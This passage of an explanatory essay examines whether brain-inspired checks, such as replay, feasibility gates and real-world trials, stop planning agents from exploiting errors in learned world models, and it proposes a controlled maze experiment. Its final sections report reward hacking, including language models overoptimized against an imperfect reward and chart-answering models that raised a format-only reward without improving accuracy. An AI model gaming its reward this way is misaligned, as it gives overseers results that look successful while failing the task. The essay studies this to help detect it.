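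A gate applied before the search can check only the agent's present situation, so the search may still find a plan that leads somewhere the model is wrong. A gate that checks each plan after the search is vulnerable because the optimizer tends to find plans about which the model is both wrong and confident. Using both gates would catch more errors, but would still miss those where the model appears reliable on both checks.

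### Testing the best plans in reality

Of the four checks that could carry over, trying the most attractive plans in the real world looks most useful, because real results are free of the model's errors. An animal does this whenever it acts on a plan. An artificial agent can do it more deliberately, by testing a new policy on a small scale before adopting it.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) used this approach in a game between two teams of five heroes. The policy trained inside a world model and gradually stopped fighting in real games. Its kills, deaths and wins in those games fell together, but nothing the researchers measured inside the model revealed the problem.

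They then retrained the model repeatedly on the policy's newest real games. They also penalised the policy for departing from the version that had done best in real games, and replaced that version only when a new candidate won in games with fresh random seeds. The final policy won 70% of its real games when playing one of the two sides.

The chosen plan needs a fresh test because picking the best of several noisy real results can reintroduce the selection effect. If ten plans all had a true value of 0, the winner would usually score above 0 in its first trial, but its score in a second trial would be 0 on average.

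A plan that rarely fails can still pass these tests. If it causes an accident 1% of the time, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 trials without one. An optimizer that produces many plans will eventually find one that does well in the tests but badly elsewhere. Like other fresh data, these tests can also miss plans that the model underrates, and some tests are too dangerous to run.

### Agents that borrow from replay

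Researchers have built several agents based on replay, mostly to improve learning or explain the brain. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) changes how DreamerV3 stores experience. DreamerV3 keeps the most recent events and discards the oldest. ARROW does this with half its memory and fills the other half with a random sample of everything the agent has experienced. The design follows the theory that the brain combines a fast memory for recent events with a slower one for general knowledge.

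ARROW, DreamerV3 and a model-free agent called TES-SAC learned six Atari games one after another, each with memory for about 524,000 observations. In the table, a score of 0 means random play and 1 means the score ARROW reached when it trained on that game alone. The figures are medians of five runs.

| Measure | ARROW | DreamerV3 | TES-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score after all six games | 0.553 | −0.029 | −0.010 |
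| Average loss on a game since learning it | 0.115 | 2.263 | 0.192 |
| Effect of earlier games on learning a new one | −0.190 | 0.612 | −0.273 |

DreamerV3 forgot almost 20 times as much as ARROW, partly because it had reached much higher scores. TES-SAC forgot little because it hadn't learned much. When ARROW used three quarters of its memory for the long-term sample instead of a quarter, its average forgetting fell from 0.341 to 0.019, but it also learned new games more slowly.

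ARROW's advantage was less consistent on six versions of CoinRun, a platform game. With the versions in their original order, ARROW forgot less than DreamerV3 but finished with a lower average score, 0.672 against 0.847. In reverse order, or with two rounds of training, ARROW had the higher average score.

These experiments measured forgetting, transfer and learning speed. An agent may do badly at an old game because its model mispredicts the game or because its policy is no longer trained on it. Alyahya and colleagues did not compare imagined returns with real ones, so their results do not show whether better memory made the policy less likely to exploit the model's errors.

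In *Brain-like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) connected a network representing the hippocampus, which learned to predict locations and rewards, to one representing the prefrontal cortex, which learned to choose moves. They did not program any replay, and signals could pass between the networks only when the agent received a reward.

The agent had to visit a checkpoint in a 5-by-5 arena before going to a larger reward. After training, the researchers froze the connections and moved the checkpoint. When the agent paused at a reward, the hippocampal network produced sequences of mostly neighbouring places, and replay of the new shortcut increased over time, as it had in rats on a similar task.

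The baselines were altered versions of the same agent. Replacing the signals from the hippocampal network with noise or zeros reduced reward, but replacing the signals sent to it did not. Agents that could send only one step of information took longer to find the moved checkpoint. Shuffling the order of the signals did little harm, which suggests that the agent needed their content more than their sequence. Wang and colleagues measured reward and exploration but did not introduce model errors to see whether replay would exploit them.

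In *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection*, Ehsani and Cheng (2026) used more realistic neurons than earlier work to simulate an agent looking for a hidden goal. Replay during rest shortened the agent's later routes and helped it reach the goal more reliably, but made little difference when the agent had hardly explored or had already practised a lot. The simulated brain had no reward signal during rest, so replay could strengthen a wrong path as easily as a right one. The study measured only travel time and success, not whether replay strengthened wrong paths.

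Other work studies how replay arises in networks that learn to predict or encode their surroundings. *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that internal noise can produce replay resembling a random walk. According to *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026), earlier theory explains such replay as sampling from the network's waking activity. Such replay would stay close to real experience, which might limit exploitation, but these studies examined how replay arises and how fast it runs, not whether it limits exploitation.

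### Would a brain's check still work in a machine?

The most serious objection is that brains search far less than machines do. A rat may replay one or two paths before a choice, so a check that stops 90% of false shortcuts could be enough to protect it. A planner that considers 9,000 options would still encounter many of the 10% that the check misses, so an equally accurate check can work well in an animal but fail in a machine.

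Physical consequences also correct an animal's model. A cat that misjudges a jump falls and learns from the error. An agent that trains only inside its learned world model can repeat the same mistake many times without correction. Copying the brain's check without this physical feedback might therefore omit the most important protection.

Evolution has also shaped what animals find rewarding and how they learn. Animals whose reward systems led them to starve or ignore danger left fewer descendants. A check that depends on hunger, pain or fear may not work in an agent that has only a score to maximise.

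Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, suggest imitating evolution as well as learning. They propose a controller that switches the agent between learning by observation and learning by action. The agent learns within each lifetime, while an outer process, like evolution, adjusts the controller and the agent's starting state. This outer process might produce checks suited to machines, but if it scored agents in a flawed simulator, it would favour controllers that exploited the flaws.

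The usual reply is that a mechanism can be useful whatever its origin. Gao and colleagues borrow ideas from research on arbitration and replay but don't claim that their system works like a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues more broadly for learning from neuroscience, on the grounds that people cope well with unfamiliar conditions and explore the world safely.

The reply is right about usefulness, but it weakens the argument from the brain. If a mechanism's origin does not matter, evidence that the brain uses it is only a reason to try it, and experiments on machines have to show that it works. People are also imperfect examples to copy, since imagined events can change their preferences even when they know the events are not real.

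### A decisive test

Researchers could test whether a check stops agents from exploiting a world model's errors by planting known errors in the model and varying how extensively agents search it. A large maze would suit this because the experimenters could calculate the true return of any policy. They would remove some walls from the model to create false shortcuts and add others to make good routes look blocked. Some errors should be of a kind the check was not designed to catch.

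The experiment would compare three agents, identical except for the check:

- **No check.** The agent follows the plan with the highest predicted return.
- **Brain-inspired check.** The agent uses one mechanism, such as a feasibility evaluator or a fallback policy.
- **Sham check.** The agent rejects the same share of simulations or plans, but at random.

The sham agent is needed because any check that blocks simulations also reduces search. If the sham agent did as well as the agent with the real check, the benefit would come from searching less, not from recognising errors.

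All three agents would get the same number of real moves and the same total computation, including any the check uses. Because an agent that uses computation on a check has less left for search, the researchers would also repeat the comparison with equal numbers of candidate plans. They would test 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates, with at least 20 training runs at each level.

The main outcome would be the gap between imagined and real return,

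gap = Ĵ(π) − J(π),

where π is the policy the agent chooses, Ĵ its return in the model and J its return in the real maze. The researchers would subtract the average gap for a fixed set of ordinary policies, in case the model overrates everything. They would also report the real return itself, since an agent that never moves would have no gap and no success.

Without a check, the gap should grow as the search gets stronger, and the real return may rise at first and then fall. A check that misses a tenth of the false shortcuts might only delay this, so that an agent with 10,000 candidates would do about as badly as an unprotected agent with 1,000. A more robust check would keep the gap small at every search strength without reducing the real return. If a check did no better than its sham version, there would be little reason to copy it for this purpose.

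Earlier studies cover parts of this design. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a simulated task, swinging a jointed arm upright, and found only small differences. But it planted no errors in the model, and an accurate model gives a planner few errors to exploit. Zhao and colleagues knew which targets were impossible, but did not systematically vary the strength of the search.

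The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a closer precedent for varying search strength. Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimized the outputs of language models against an imperfect learned reward and judged the results with a stronger reward model. As optimization increased, the scores from the stronger model eventually fell. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of many outputs, a method that makes search strength easy to control.

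### When the reward itself is wrong

No check on a world model can correct a badly chosen reward. If the designer of the six-square maze rewards the agent for reaching B instead of the food at C, an agent with a perfect model will go to B and receive the reward it predicted. Its imagined and real returns would match, so the proposed test would not detect the mistake.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from models that answer questions about charts. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, training raised the reward 4.7-fold but accuracy only 1.1-fold. More real trials scored by the same rule would have confirmed the gain in reward without showing how little accuracy had improved.

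A better world model could make this problem worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong reward more effectively. To find the mistake, people have to judge the results by something other than that reward, such as whether the agent reached the food or answered the question correctly.
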